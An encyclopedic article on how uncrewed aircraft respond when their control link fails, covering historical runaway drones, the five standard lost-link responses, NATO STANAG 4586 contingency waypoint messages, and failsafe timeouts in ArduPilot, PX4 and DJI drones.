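# Lost-link contingency behaviors in uncrewed aircraft

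## What an uncrewed aircraft does when its control link fails

An uncrewed aircraft flies without a pilot on board. A remote pilot at a control station steers or supervises it over a radio or satellite connection called the control link (official texts call it the C2 link, for command and control). If the link fails, the aircraft stays in the air and nobody can steer it. Engineers and operators therefore store instructions on board, usually before take-off, to keep to the route, circle, fly home, land, or end the flight. The aircraft's automatic behavior after the link fails is called its lost-link response. The problem is the same for a one-kilogram camera drone and a military aircraft of several tonnes, but the responses differ a good deal.

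In an early failure in California, on 16 August 1956, the US Navy lost control of an F6F-5K Hellcat, a Second World War fighter converted into a radio-controlled target for missile tests. It took off from Point Mugu, on the coast, at 11:34 a.m. Ground radios controlled such drones during take-off, then a crewed "mother plane" took over, according to Santa Clarita Valley History In Pictures' *208 Rockets Fired at Runaway Plane*, a newspaper report from the following day. The Hellcat stopped responding and began a climbing turn toward Los Angeles. The Navy had armed the mother plane for such an emergency, as Pageant's *The Battle of Palmdale* (1957) recounted, but its pilot fired 200 rounds and missed. Two Air Force F-89D Scorpion jets then fired 208 unguided rockets but failed to bring the drone down. It ran out of fuel almost two and a half hours after take-off and crashed in the desert east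 of Palmdale.

Nearly all the damage came from the rockets, which started brush fires, went through houses and riddled a moving car with fragments, but injured no one. Pageant reports that 435 acres burned, while the fires listed in The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*, a later account, add up to about 600. The two accounts also differ on whether the wreck burned. Neither establishes what failed or describes any automatic response aboard the Hellcat. The Navy had launched more than a thousand drones in ten years without a similar emergency, and its contingency plan was for a second aircraft to shoot the drone down with guns. When that failed, people in the air and on the ground had minutes to decide whether to let the drone run out of fuel over sparsely populated country or shoot before it turned back toward the city.

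Smaller targets already had a better safeguard. The Radioplane company's OQ-2A, a 49-kilogram gunnery target first flown in early 1942, opened a parachute automatically when it lost the signal, according to *Radioplane OQ-14/TDD*, a reference page on the series. Maxwell (1992), in *When Model Airplanes First Went to War*, described the mechanism from his wartime work as a Navy radio technician. The transmitter could send five audio tones on one carrier wave, four of which moved the rudder and elevator. The fifth, at 955 hertz, ran continuously, and as long as the receiver picked it up, a relay held the parachute hatch shut. One second after the tone stopped, the hatch sprang open, which pulled the rip cord and switched off the engine. Crews ended ordinary flights the same way, by cutting the tones with a switch on the control box (Winters, 1946, *Radio Operated Airplane*), so every normal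 landing also tested the emergency mechanism.

The receivers, however, behaved erratically in humid sea air. Maxwell recalled that his unit grew so tired of salt-soaked aircraft that he began fastening the hatch shut before launch, apparently without telling the officer at the controls. This solved the problem but also removed the protection. Later target drones used the same idea. The jet-powered Firebee of 1951 opened its parachute if the engine or the remote control equipment failed, according to *Teledyne Ryan Q-2/KDA/xQM-34/BGM-34 Firebee*. *MIL-T-18232B(AS)*, a US military specification for targets, required the parachute to open "at a specified time" after the radio carrier disappeared, but left the length of the delay open.

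### The control link and the causes of its loss

A control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns its position, fuel state, warnings and often video. If only the uplink fails, the remote pilot can still monitor the aircraft but cannot control it. If only the downlink fails, commands still arrive, but the pilot must send them without current data from the aircraft. The aircraft can detect an uplink failure by itself because it stops receiving signals, but it can detect a downlink failure only if the control station reports the problem over the uplink.

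The simplest links run directly between two antennas and need a mostly clear line between them. Over smooth ground, the earth's curvature limits their range to roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in meters. With a ground antenna at 2 meters, the limit is about 325 kilometers for an aircraft at 6,000 meters and about 50 kilometers for one at 120 meters. Hills and buildings make the lower aircraft's range much shorter. A satellite relay reaches beyond the horizon, but it adds equipment that can fail and, if the satellite is geostationary, about a quarter of a second's delay each way.

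CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a flight-training page, lists interference, faulty equipment, terrain and excessive distance as causes of loss. Interference can also be deliberate, as in jamming. In each case the aircraft stops receiving a signal, but the causes call for different remedies. An aircraft that has flown behind a hill or out of range will probably regain the link if it goes back the way it came. Changing position won't help if a computer in the control station has crashed, and turning back may not help if the link is being jammed, because the jamming may well cover the route home.

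Link losses also tend to occur alongside other problems. In January 2018 a small police-type quadcopter, an Aeryon SkyRanger, met winds above its maker's limits over Brixton in London and drifted behind a five-storey building. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation agency, found that the building had probably blocked the signal. In a police flight over Poole, described by CHIRP, a British safety-reporting program, wind carried a quadcopter out of the pilot's sight before communication failed. In both accidents the wind caused trouble before the link failed, although student projects and standards often assume that everything except the link is working.

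### From silence to a response

Most modern links carry a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals so that each side can tell the other is still connected. When heartbeats stop arriving, a timer on the aircraft starts, and it resets if one gets through. If none arrives within a set period, called the link timeout, the aircraft declares lost link and starts its stored response. Until then it continues whatever it was doing, including a turn or a descent.

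A longer timeout keeps brief fades from triggering the lost-link response but leaves the aircraft unsupervised for longer. The Radioplane target waited one second, and a brief fade was enough to end the flight. In ten seconds, a small drone at 15 meters per second covers 150 meters, and a larger aircraft at 200 knots covers about a kilometer.

When an aircraft loses its link, the remote pilot and air traffic control need time to recognize the problem and respond. *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization* (Dean, Lubkowski et al., 2012), a George Mason University student project for the research organization MITRE, includes a draft timeline with separate rows for the aircraft, the pilot and air traffic control. The aircraft and the pilot each detect the loss, and the pilot tries to contact the controller. The controller then has to identify which aircraft is affected and anticipate its first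 maneuver. The team proposed measuring how long identification takes and how long the controller then waits for the maneuver, and assumed that a shorter wait makes the aircraft more predictable. That seems doubtful in busy airspace, where a controller who has just learned of the problem might prefer a minute of straight flight to an immediate turn.

According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, the stored procedure runs until the link returns or the aircraft ends the flight safely. The aircraft also needs an instruction for when the link returns. It might resume its mission at once, or continue the lost-link response until the remote pilot has checked its condition and taken over. If the link is intermittent, resuming at once can make the aircraft switch back and forth between its mission and the lost-link response. An aircraft may also fail to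 carry out the response at all, as a US Air Force Reaper did over Afghanistan in 2009.

### The five basic responses

**Continue.** The aircraft flies its planned route, usually to the planned landing. The planner has already allowed enough fuel for the trip and checked the route against terrain. Controllers have the same route and can keep other traffic away from it. Continuing depends on the plan still being current. If a controller turned the aircraft off its route ten minutes before the link failed, the stored route may no longer match the one the controller expects. If the link failed because the aircraft flew out of range, continuing can take it even farther from the transmitter. The aircraft also needs working navigation and a way to land automatically at its destination.

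An aircraft that **loiters** flies a repeated pattern around a fixed point, or hovers there. Loitering suits outages that are likely to be short, because the aircraft stays near its last known position while technicians restart a console or interference passes. It will not restore a link blocked by a hill if the aircraft keeps circling behind that hill. The aircraft needs navigation good enough to hold the pattern, enough height to clear the ground throughout it, and airspace that controllers can keep empty. Loitering also uses fuel or battery charge that the aircraft needs for its next action, so it must have a time limit and an instruction to follow when that limit is reached. A small multicopter may be able to loiter for only a few minutes.

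Return-to-home is an automatic flight back to a stored point, usually the take-off point. It tends to restore links lost because of range or terrain. But the aircraft must have enough fuel or battery to get back, possibly against the wind, and the stored point must still be a safe place to land. The height of the return also matters, since a straight line home may cross other aircraft's paths or a ridge that the outbound route avoided. The AAIB (2021) recorded that in March 2021 a DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise flying in a disused quarry in Dudley started an automatic return after about four minutes, did not climb to its programmed 80 meters, and hit something.

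**Land.** Landing in place suits an aircraft with little battery left because it avoids a flight to another site. It assumes that the surface below is safe to land on, but that surface might be a road, a lake or a garden. A multicopter can descend vertically if it can hold its position. A large fixed-wing aircraft needs a runway or a prepared site, so it has to divert to one and land automatically. Descent also lowers the antenna, which makes the link harder to recover. The Poole quadcopter began an automatic landing when its battery ran low and struck the wall of a house. At Brixton, a software error commanded a landing away from the home point, the link failed during the descent, and the aircraft hit a tree.

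**Terminate.** Flight termination deliberately ends the flight at once, for example by cutting the engine or opening a parachute. It needs no fuel reserve, navigation or route clear of hills. Its safety depends on what is below the aircraft, including any air traffic. It works well over an empty firing range, where it keeps a runaway aircraft from reaching a city, but it could be the worst of the five behaviors over the city itself. It is also the only one that a returning link cannot reverse, so a short timeout that would do little harm before a loiter can end the flight over a brief outage.

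Operators can combine these responses in sequence, so that the aircraft loiters for a set time, returns, and lands or terminates its flight if it can't complete the return. There is little evidence on what aircraft do in practice. In *Initial Approach to Collect Small Unmanned Aircraft System Off-nominal Operational Situations Data*, Jung, Drew and colleagues collected voluntary reports from operators in a 2017 NASA flight campaign. When asked what action followed an abnormal event, operators reported three landings in place, two returns to base, two terminations and one impact with terrain. None reported loitering. But the 13 answers covered navigation and control failures as well as lost links, and five were "other."

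### Who chooses the response, and when

Several people determine the response, often over several years. The manufacturer decides which responses are available and which is the default. The operator writes procedures, sometimes subject to an aviation authority's approval. Before take-off, the remote pilot loads the home point, heights, timeout and any contingency route, which is a path stored for use only if a specified failure occurs. NATO's STANAG 4586 has a message format for such routes. None of these people can change the response after the link fails, and the link could fail at any time, so the stored response has to be right throughout the flight.

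A lost-link response that was right at take-off can soon become wrong. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 meters per second flies out with a 5-meter-per-second tailwind. Its ground speed is 20 meters per second on the way out but only 10 on the way back, so the return takes twice as long. If it draws power at a steady rate, it must turn back after using a third of its endurance, or earlier if it is to keep a reserve. In still air, the limit would be half. Beyond the turning point, a drone set to return home would run out of battery on the way, so the remote pilot should have replaced that setting with a nearer landing site by then.

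Besides wind, the contingency route may need revising because an air traffic controller assigns a new altitude, another aircraft closes the runway, or the home point is a ship that has moved. The remote pilot, or software under the pilot's supervision, therefore needs to send the aircraft a new contingency route at the start of each stage of the flight. This adds work, and an update that reaches the aircraft but not the controller causes confusion.

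Dean and colleagues started from that confusion and found that procedures varied with manufacturer and operator, so controllers had to anticipate many possible maneuvers. Seven years later, the UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was still asking for standard procedures. Its *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019) also recommended giving controllers easy access to each aircraft's lost-link routing and listing the control station's telephone number in the flight plan.

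### Lost link, lost navigation and the transponder codes

Lost link is a failure of communication, and an aircraft that has lost its link may still be able to determine its position to within a few meters. In lost navigation, the aircraft cannot determine its position, but the remote pilot may still have a perfect connection to it and can sometimes steer it by camera. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, uses different signals from the control link, and Jung and colleagues tested for the two failures separately. They counted navigation as lost when the receiver tracked six or fewer satellites for at least ten seconds, and the link as lost when the signal received at the aircraft stayed at or below −90 dBm, a typical limit of radio sensitivity, for more than ten seconds.

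The distinction matters because four of the five responses depend on navigation. Without a position, an aircraft cannot follow its route, hold a proper loiter or find its way home, and it drifts during a vertical landing unless cameras or other sensors can take over. A jammer that blocks both the control and navigation signals therefore cuts off the remote pilot and disables most of the stored responses at the same time.

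A transponder broadcasts a four-digit code in reply to radar, and an uncrewed aircraft that carries one can use code 7400 to signal a lost link to air traffic controllers. The remote pilot can no longer control the aircraft but may still be able to tell the controller, by telephone if necessary, what it should do next. Code 7600 means radio failure, in which the pilot still controls the aircraft but has lost voice contact with air traffic control. Code 7700 declares a general emergency, such as an engine failure or a fire. Having a separate code for a lost link lets controllers treat it as much less serious when it occurs on its own and the aircraft is following its programmed route with plenty of fuel. Most small drones carry no transponder and cannot send these codes.

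### How often links fail, and how often a crash follows

In the 2017 NASA campaign, Jung and colleagues found lost links in 4 of the 47 flights with usable signal data (8.5 percent) and lost navigation in 2 of 118 flights (1.7 percent). With only four events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lost-link rate runs from about 3 to 20 percent. Conditions also favored the radio link, with distances of 2,300 to 4,200 feet and a clear line of sight between aircraft and control station. The researchers received no usable link data for the other 71 flights and suspected that some operators were not monitoring the signal at all.

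The FAA's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight) describes test flights that simulated a long pipeline inspection. A direct C-band radio was available 90.19 percent of the time, a mobile-phone network 97.37 percent and a satellite link 98.51 percent. Per hour of flight, that is almost six minutes without the radio and a little under one without the satellite. Switching among all three raised availability to 99.98 percent, which leaves less than a second per hour without a link. If the three had failed independently, all would have been down together about 0.004 percent of the time, but the measured downtime was roughly five times that. Either the same conditions degraded more than one link at once or the switching itself caused some downtime. Availability also doesn't measure the length of each gap, which determines whether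 a timeout is triggered.

In 2014 the Washington Post reviewed some 50,000 pages of US military accident reports and counted 418 drone crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A, the most serious category, according to AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014). Links were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, according to AVweb's *400 Military Drone Crashes Since 2001*. That share includes both links whose failure began the trouble and links that failed because the aircraft was already breaking up.

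This figure is the share of crashes that involved a lost link, not a one-in-four chance of crashing after losing the link. Suppose a fleet loses its link on 500 flights and crashes four times, once after a lost link. A quarter of its crashes involved a lost link, but only one in 500 lost links ended in a crash. Calculating the second rate requires knowing how many flights lost their link and returned safely, and accident files do not include those flights.

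The other collections have the same gap. Drone Wars UK's *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) lists 254 crashes of drones over 150 kilograms between 2009 and 2018, drawn from official investigations, freedom-of-information requests and press reports. Some detail of the cause is available for 56 percent of them. The report includes lost link among the recurring causes but gives no percentage for it. Seventy percent of the aircraft were American, partly because the United States flies so many and publishes investigations. Drone Wars UK also keeps a running database, last updated in June 2024, which it describes as "almost certainly not complete." The only entry from 2018 onward labeled "lost link" is a Heron 1 operated by the European border agency Frontex, which came down off Crete in August 2023. Most entries give little more than the phase of flight, so this count is a poor guide to the true number.

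Civil figures are even less specific. *Tech issues cause most drone accidents, study finds* (2016) reports that Graham Wild, Glenn Baxter and John Murray attributed 64 percent of more than 150 civil drone incidents from 2006 to 2016 to technical problems, a category that includes far more than radio link failures. Reporting rules partly explain the shortage of data. On the *UAS Flight Anomaly Report*, a US form, the loss of a safety-critical link counts as an "anomaly" if it falls below the threshold for an accident, incident or occurrence. An aircraft that loses its link, flies home and lands as programmed would at most produce one of these forms and would not appear in a list of crashes.

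## STANAG 4586: how NATO writes contingencies into a flight plan

STANAG 4586 is a standardization agreement among NATO countries on the messages that control stations and uncrewed aircraft exchange. Its purpose is to let one station fly several nations' aircraft. In a draft of the third edition, NATO described most existing systems as "stove pipes," each with its own radio link, message formats and station. A force with several types of aircraft needed as many types of station, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability*. A company that builds both an aircraft and its station can store the lost-link response in any form. With a shared station, the software at both ends must interpret the crew's lost-link instructions the same way, so the standard breaks them down into numbered messages and fields.

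The core control system is the station software that the remote pilot uses to plan and fly a mission with any compliant aircraft. The vehicle-specific module translates between the standard messages and the private commands of one aircraft type. The standard allows the module to run in the station, in the aircraft or in both. Kim and colleagues, engineers at the South Korean defense company Hanwha Systems, consider it most realistic to have at least one module aboard the aircraft.

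The module's location affects how the aircraft detects a lost link. The standard has a heartbeat, message 16002, which contains little more than a time stamp and lets the core system and the module each check that the other is running. If the module is aboard the aircraft, the heartbeat crosses the radio link, and its absence can start a timer. If the module runs on a computer beside the pilot, heartbeats can continue while the aircraft is out of contact, so the manufacturer has to provide another way to detect the loss.

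NATO also splits control into levels that a station can hold separately. Level 3 covers the camera or other payload, level 4 the aircraft in flight, and level 5 its launch and recovery. A station may therefore fly an aircraft that it has no authority to land. If the link fails and the aircraft returns to base, a different crew may have to land it, so both crews need the same contingency plan.

### Rules of safety

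After a failure such as a lost link, the aircraft automatically carries out recovery actions that NATO calls "rules of safety." The remote pilot selects them during mission planning, for example by defining a recovery route. Sets of rules differ in how much they prioritize emergency action over the mission.

The draft's definition does not rank those priorities or list options to choose from. NATO wrote the standard without assuming any country's way of operating, so the planner decides how much of the mission is worth finishing without a pilot. An aircraft that records its images on board might as well complete its last pass before returning, but one that streams live video has much less reason to stay, because nobody may be receiving it.

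The mission plan consists of a route, a payload plan, a data link plan and safety rules. The messages encode many of the safety rules in the route, as a pair of numbers attached to each waypoint.

### Contingencies as waypoint numbers

A waypoint is a point on the route with a latitude, a longitude and usually an altitude. The core system uploads each waypoint of the mission in its own copy of message 13002. The message contains the waypoint's number, position, altitude and speed, and the number of the next waypoint. A zero in the "next" field normally marks the end of the route.

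Two more fields in the same message hold the emergency plan. Contingency Waypoint A is where the aircraft goes if a type A contingency requires it to abandon the mission, and Contingency Waypoint B does the same for type B. If a field is set to zero, the aircraft continues the planned mission for that type of contingency. The planner can change both values at every waypoint, and there can be more than 65,000 waypoints.

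A planner enters zeros in these fields to put the mission first, or the number of a waypoint on the way home to put recovery first. But planning software might well also enter zero in a field that nobody filled in. The aircraft would then have an order to carry on, and a colleague checking the plan couldn't tell whether anyone had intended it.

Message 13001 gives each route a name, a first waypoint and a type, which can be launch, approach, flight, contingency A or contingency B. A route without a stated type counts as ordinary flight. These messages do not tie A to a lost link or B to a failing engine, so someone has to assign those meanings separately. A visiting crew that reverses them will upload a valid plan with the routes assigned to the wrong emergencies.

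Message 13003 adds a loiter to a waypoint. The planner sets its length in seconds and picks a circle, a racetrack, a figure eight or a hover. Other fields set the pattern's size, compass bearing and direction of turn. A zero in the time field means that the loiter has no end, whereas a zero in the preceding message means that the aircraft carries on. On a contingency route, an endless loiter would keep the aircraft circling until the link came back or the fuel ran out.

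Waypoints can also trigger actions, such as pointing a camera (message 13004) or switching lights and radios (message 13005). Message 13005 can set a data link to "receive only" when the aircraft sets off for a waypoint. The station then receives nothing on that link, as planned, but the aircraft still receives commands and has no reason to start its lost-link response. A pilot who has forgotten this setting may think the link is lost.

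Other actions depend on the failure itself. Message 36000 attaches conditions to an "activity," which is a command with an identifying number. A condition can be a time, a waypoint, or the occurrence of contingency A or B. In one of NATO's examples, an aircraft changes its transponder code if contingency A occurs. To make it broadcast 7400, the code for lost link, a planner could send a transponder command (message 5000) containing that code and label it activity 7. A message 36000 would then make activity 7 conditional on contingency A. If an activity has several conditions, such as passing waypoint 4 and the occurrence of contingency A, the aircraft carries it out only when all of them hold. If either condition should be enough, the planner has to create a second activity with a copy of the command.

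The module answers every such condition with a message that accepts it or gives a reason for refusing it, such as an unavailable resource or a timing conflict, so the pilot can fix the problem before the link is lost. Checks on the contingency waypoints are weaker. The module can report that an aircraft type does not support a field. Message 14000 reports whether the upload finished and can request a missing waypoint. The pilot can also download the stored mission and compare it with the original. None of these checks shows that the aircraft will have enough fuel to reach the contingency waypoint.

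Crews can upload a mission before or during flight, so they can replace a contingency route that has gone out of date. A "load mission" command signals to the module that all the waypoints have arrived, and the module then converts the mission and loads it into the aircraft. If the link fails halfway through an upload, a well-designed module would keep the old plan in force, but the message definition doesn't specify this.

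### Delay, and who has control when the link returns

None of those mission fields sets a link timeout. The draft's mission uploads stop at message 13006, but *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft into NextGen Automation Systems* (Paczan, Cooper and Zakrzewski, 2012) describes another, message 13007, called Define Contingency. The paper, written at the US research organization MITRE, cites a 2012 text of edition 3. The published edition, NATO's *STANAG 4586 (Ed. 3), Standardization Agreement* (2012), is dated 9 November 2012. Define Contingency was probably a late addition.

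According to Paczan and colleagues, a planner can assign a contingency route to a waypoint, a route, a whole mission or an area, and to a specific kind of failure. For example, one route might apply only if critical avionics fail after the aircraft crosses a particular waypoint. A flight could have dozens or hundreds of these routes. An area is a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude and a start and end time, so a planner could store one response for a lake and another for the town beside it.

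Some contingencies also have a delay time between when the failure conditions are met and when the aircraft starts its response. For a lost link, it works much like the timeout on a small drone. The standard defines the other setting, the "required manual restore time," as the time before the lost-link maneuver in which a restored link "will not result in automatic recovery" of control by the station.

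Suppose the delay is 60 seconds and the manual restore time is 15. If the link returns 30 seconds after it fails, the station regains control automatically. If it returns after 50 seconds, the aircraft is within 15 seconds of its maneuver, and the pilot has to take control deliberately. This rule is probably meant to prevent control from changing hands just as the aircraft begins to turn, perhaps while the pilot is still on the phone to air traffic control. The quoted definition does not cover a link that returns after the maneuver has begun. Requiring a deliberate takeover in that case too would stop an intermittent link from repeatedly interrupting the response.

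### A six-waypoint mission

Suppose an aircraft flies at 30 meters per second, in still air, to photograph a reservoir. A square firing range, 30 kilometers on each side, lies between the airfield and the reservoir, so the aircraft has to go around it. The range's southwest corner is 5 kilometers east and 5 kilometers north of the airfield. The crew has agreed that contingency A means a lost link. The mission has six waypoints, and the crew has stored three more, numbered 101 to 103, as a contingency route.

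| Waypoint | Km east of airfield | Km north of airfield | Loiter | Next waypoint | Contingency waypoint A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | none | 2 | 103 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | none | 3 | 102 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | none | 4 | 102 |
| 4 (reservoir) | 40 | 40 | 20 minutes | 5 | 101 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | none | 6 | 101 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 40 | none | 102 | 0 |
| 102 | 0 | 20 | 10 minutes | 103 | 0 |
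| 103 | 0 | 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

On one flight, the link fails halfway between waypoints 3 and 4, with the aircraft north of the range and heading east. Because the aircraft is flying toward waypoint 4, whose contingency value is 101, it turns around and flies 20 kilometers back to the corner at 101. It then flies another 20 kilometers south to 102, circles there for ten minutes in case the link returns, and flies the last 15 kilometers to 103. The whole response takes about 41 minutes. A 60-second delay before the turn would carry the aircraft another 1.8 kilometers east and add two minutes.

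On another flight, the aircraft loses its link on the way home, 20 kilometers south of waypoint 5. It is flying toward waypoint 6, where the value is zero, so it continues as planned and arrives in a little over eight minutes. A detour to a loiter would gain nothing, since the aircraft is already approaching the airfield.

Both flights depend on the aircraft using the values of the waypoint ahead of it, an assumption that isn't in the table. The definition of the contingency field doesn't specify which waypoint applies, so the planner and the module's programmers could both follow the text and still read it differently. The MITRE example of a contingency condition refers to the last waypoint crossed. If the programmers read the field that way, the first aircraft would take its value from waypoint 3 and fly straight to 102, crossing about 14 kilometers of the live-firing range. The second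 would take its value from waypoint 5, turn back north to 101, and need about 41 minutes instead of eight.

If the crew has also stored the conditional transponder command, the aircraft broadcasts 7400 on both flights, because the command depends on the contingency, not the waypoint values. An air traffic controller would see the same code before a U-turn and before a routine arrival, and would need the table to know which to expect.

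### Why civil flight plans cannot hold these routes

Paczan and colleagues examined whether controllers could get that information from a flight plan, the form crews file before departure. They compared NATO's routes with two flight plan formats, an older US one and a newer one from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. Neither format could hold everything in an uncrewed aircraft's route.

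The ICAO format can handle plain waypoints. For example, the entry 4602N07805W/N0500F350 gives a position of 46°02′ north and 78°05′ west, where the aircraft changes to 500 knots and 35,000 feet. But the US system for managing traffic flow removed such changes and modeled the flight at its initial cruising speed and altitude until the descent.

Loitering fits less well, because a planner could enter a delay at a point only as a length of time. The entry could not include the pattern's shape or radius, or an instruction to leave after a number of laps or at a certain fuel level, all of which the NATO format allows. Europe's flight-planning system also had an entry for special activity between two points, up to nine per flight, but it did not describe the flight path either.

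The European system also rejected a route that used the same point twice unless the planner renamed the repeated point. The reservoir mission would need this renaming because waypoints 3 and 5 are the same corner. New names had a two-digit limit, which allowed no more than 100 repeats. US software rejected routes with more than 46 elements, and some systems rejected any flight longer than 24 hours, which rules out some of the missions long-endurance aircraft are built for.

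There was no place for contingency routes, and Paczan and colleagues found no plans to create one. Each route would need as much data as the main route, plus the conditions that activate it. If a condition referred to an area, the air traffic computers would also need the polygon that defines it. Filing the routes as extra flight plans would not be enough, because a controller who saw forty possible routes without their conditions would have little idea which one the aircraft would follow.

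They proposed a data connection between control stations and air traffic control, preferably over the ground. A connection relayed through the aircraft would probably fail along with the control link, just when controllers needed it. After a failure, the station would send the time and type of failure and the current contingency procedure, and "LOST" would appear beside the aircraft on the controller's screen. Software could check the new route for conflicts with other traffic. This was a prototype for 2018 or later.

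### What the format leaves out

A contingency waypoint sets the aircraft's destination, and the planner has to work out beforehand whether the aircraft can reach it. In the MITRE description, the aircraft can leave a loop at a set fuel level. But neither that description nor the draft's waypoint message includes a way to choose between two destinations based on remaining fuel or wind strength.

Planners can partly work around this limitation by adding waypoints. The 40-kilometer leg to the reservoir has a single lost-link response. An extra waypoint partway along would allow two, perhaps a return to the airfield from the first part and a diversion to a strip near the reservoir from the second. The planner would put the waypoint where the aircraft, in the forecast wind, would no longer have enough fuel to return. If the wind turned out stronger than forecast, the waypoint would no longer mark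 that point.

The waypoint message also has fields for only two contingency types, A and B, but an engine failure, a lost link and a loss of satellite navigation need at least three responses. The two fields have no order of priority, so the plan doesn't specify what happens if A and B occur together. Only the conditions attached to activities have a priority value, from 0 to 100.

The draft also gives little detail about the end of the flight. A zero in the "next" field only marks the last waypoint, and the reservoir example assumes that the aircraft can land itself from there. Of the draft's mission messages, only message 13006, a 20-character text for actions specific to one aircraft type, could carry an instruction to open a parachute or cut the engine. A foreign station can pass that text along, but its crew may not know what it does. This is awkward because the standard is meant to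 let crews fly unfamiliar aircraft, and flight termination is the response they most need to understand.

### Edition 4 and proposals from the aircraft

NATO published edition 4 on 5 April 2017 and moved the technical text into a separate document, AEP-84. Edition 4 is probably still in force, since Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists it in a catalogue of valid NATO standards with entries as late as December 2025. A reseller's page for NATO's *AEP-84 Volume 2* (2017) marks that volume as superseded by AEP-97A in 2021, but the ministry's catalogue is newer and includes both volumes. According to Janes, a broader standard, STANAG 4817, covers the control of uncrewed systems in all domains.

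Edition 4 has two volumes, so "edition 4" alone does not identify the set of messages an aircraft uses. Kim and colleagues explain that Volume I continues the work of an industry group behind edition 2, while Volume II comes from the NATO specialist team behind edition 3. They count 196 standard messages in Volume II. Four mission messages were added since the previous edition and none was removed, so Define Contingency should still be there. However, message numbers can change meaning between versions. Message 36300 defines an area such as a no-fly zone in the edition 3 draft, but in edition 4 it is a request from the aircraft for permission to act.

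One addition is a "lost link delay timer," which temporarily prevents other stations from taking control of an aircraft that has lost contact with its own station. Kim and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has released a guided weapon and must keep its laser on the target for a set time. The timer blocks any takeover until that time is up. This prevents interruptions to the guidance, including by a second crew that might have good reason to interrupt it.

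Edition 4 also lets the aircraft propose an action. In earlier editions, commands came from the pilot, apart from stored responses. Now, when the aircraft detects a problem, such as a possible collision or bad weather, it can send the pilot a suggested response (message 36300). The pilot can ask for details (36303) and then accept or refuse (36301), and the aircraft reports the outcome (36302). The messages came from ASTRAEA, a British research program on flying uncrewed aircraft in civil airspace.

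In their abstract, Kim and colleagues describe this as the aircraft, rather than a remote operator, directly deciding how to handle an emergency. In their step-by-step procedure, however, the pilot approves the maneuver before the aircraft flies it. This requires a working link in both directions, so once the link is lost, the aircraft has only the contingencies already stored on board. The mechanism could help earlier in the flight. If the aircraft measured a stronger headwind on the way home than the planner had expected, it could propose a nearer contingency waypoint, and the pilot could approve it while the link still worked.

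## Return-to-home in ArduPilot, PX4 and consumer drones

The pilot of a small drone usually picks one lost-link response from a menu for the whole flight, most often return-to-home, whereas a NATO planner can store a different response at every waypoint. ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source autopilots, the software that flies the aircraft. They run on machines from hobby quadcopters to survey planes, and anyone can read their manuals and code. DJI, the market leader in consumer drones, keeps its code private, but accident investigators have described how one of its models responds. All three use "failsafe" to mean an automatic response to a failure.

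### Two links and two timers

Many small drones have two control links. A hand controller sends the pilot's stick positions over one radio, while ground-station software on a laptop or tablet exchanges data with the aircraft over another. ArduPilot runs a separate timer for each link. *Radio Failsafe*, a page in the multicopter manual, covers the hand controller's timer, which runs if the pilot switches the controller off or flies out of range, or if the receiver loses power. *GCS Failsafe* (ground control station) covers the other timer, which counts the seconds since the last heartbeat message.

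ArduPilot's default lost-link timeout is five seconds for the ground station. For the hand controller, it is one second, according to *ArduPilot飞控之FAILSAFE机制*, a Chinese blog post about the software. The timeout is three seconds on DJI's Inspire 2, a camera drone, according to *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving DJI Inspire 2* (2022), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from DeltaQuad's manual for a long-range drone, lists the longest of these defaults, one minute.

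| Aircraft or autopilot | Link | Default timeout | Distance covered at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot multicopter | Hand controller | 1 second | 12 m |
| DJI Inspire 2 | Hand controller | 3 seconds | 36 m |
| ArduPilot multicopter | Ground station | 5 seconds | 60 m |
| DeltaQuad | Ground station | 60 seconds | 720 m |

A pilot flying by hand needs a short timeout because, if the signal stops while the stick is fully forward, the aircraft keeps following that command until the timer runs out. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* therefore tells users to keep this setting short. A ground station mostly supervises a route already stored on board, so losing the link for a few seconds matters less.

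A timer can detect a lost link only if the receiver stops sending data when the signal drops. Some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions instead, so the autopilot can't detect the loss. Users have to set the receiver to stop sending, or to send a throttle value lower than the stick can produce. The receiver can also be set to select return-to-home itself, but ArduPilot strongly advises against this. The autopilot treats the change as an ordinary pilot command, and that command can override the response to a low battery.

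Interference can also corrupt a signal without cutting it off. A drone had an accident at an event with more than 93,000 spectators, many of whom were probably using their phones. The operator told ATSB investigators that the drone had behaved as if its signal was confused rather than lost. If the signal had been lost, the drone would have returned to its starting point or, without GPS, held its position and then descended slowly.

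ArduPilot's ground-station timer also stays off until a ground station first connects, regardless of the settings. This suits a hobbyist who flies without a laptop, but it leaves a pilot who relies on the timer unprotected if the laptop fails to connect and the pilot doesn't notice.

In *Copter GCS failsafe* (2014), a mailing-list discussion, one developer worried that brief link losses would cause unexpected returns or landings. Charles Taylor, a user, wrote that his FAA flight permissions had required a return when the telemetry link failed, even though a pilot could still fly the aircraft with a hand controller. Another participant, Bill Bonney, wanted the aircraft to loiter before returning or landing.

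### What happens when the timer runs out

When the link is lost, ArduPilot's multicopter software first checks the state of the aircraft. If the motors are off, it does nothing. It stops the motors if the aircraft has landed, or if the pilot is flying in Stabilize or Acro, two manual modes, with the throttle at its minimum. As written, the throttle rule also applies in flight, so a pilot who has cut the throttle to dive could lose the motors because of a brief dropout. A setting called AirMode prevents this when the lost link is the one to the hand controller.

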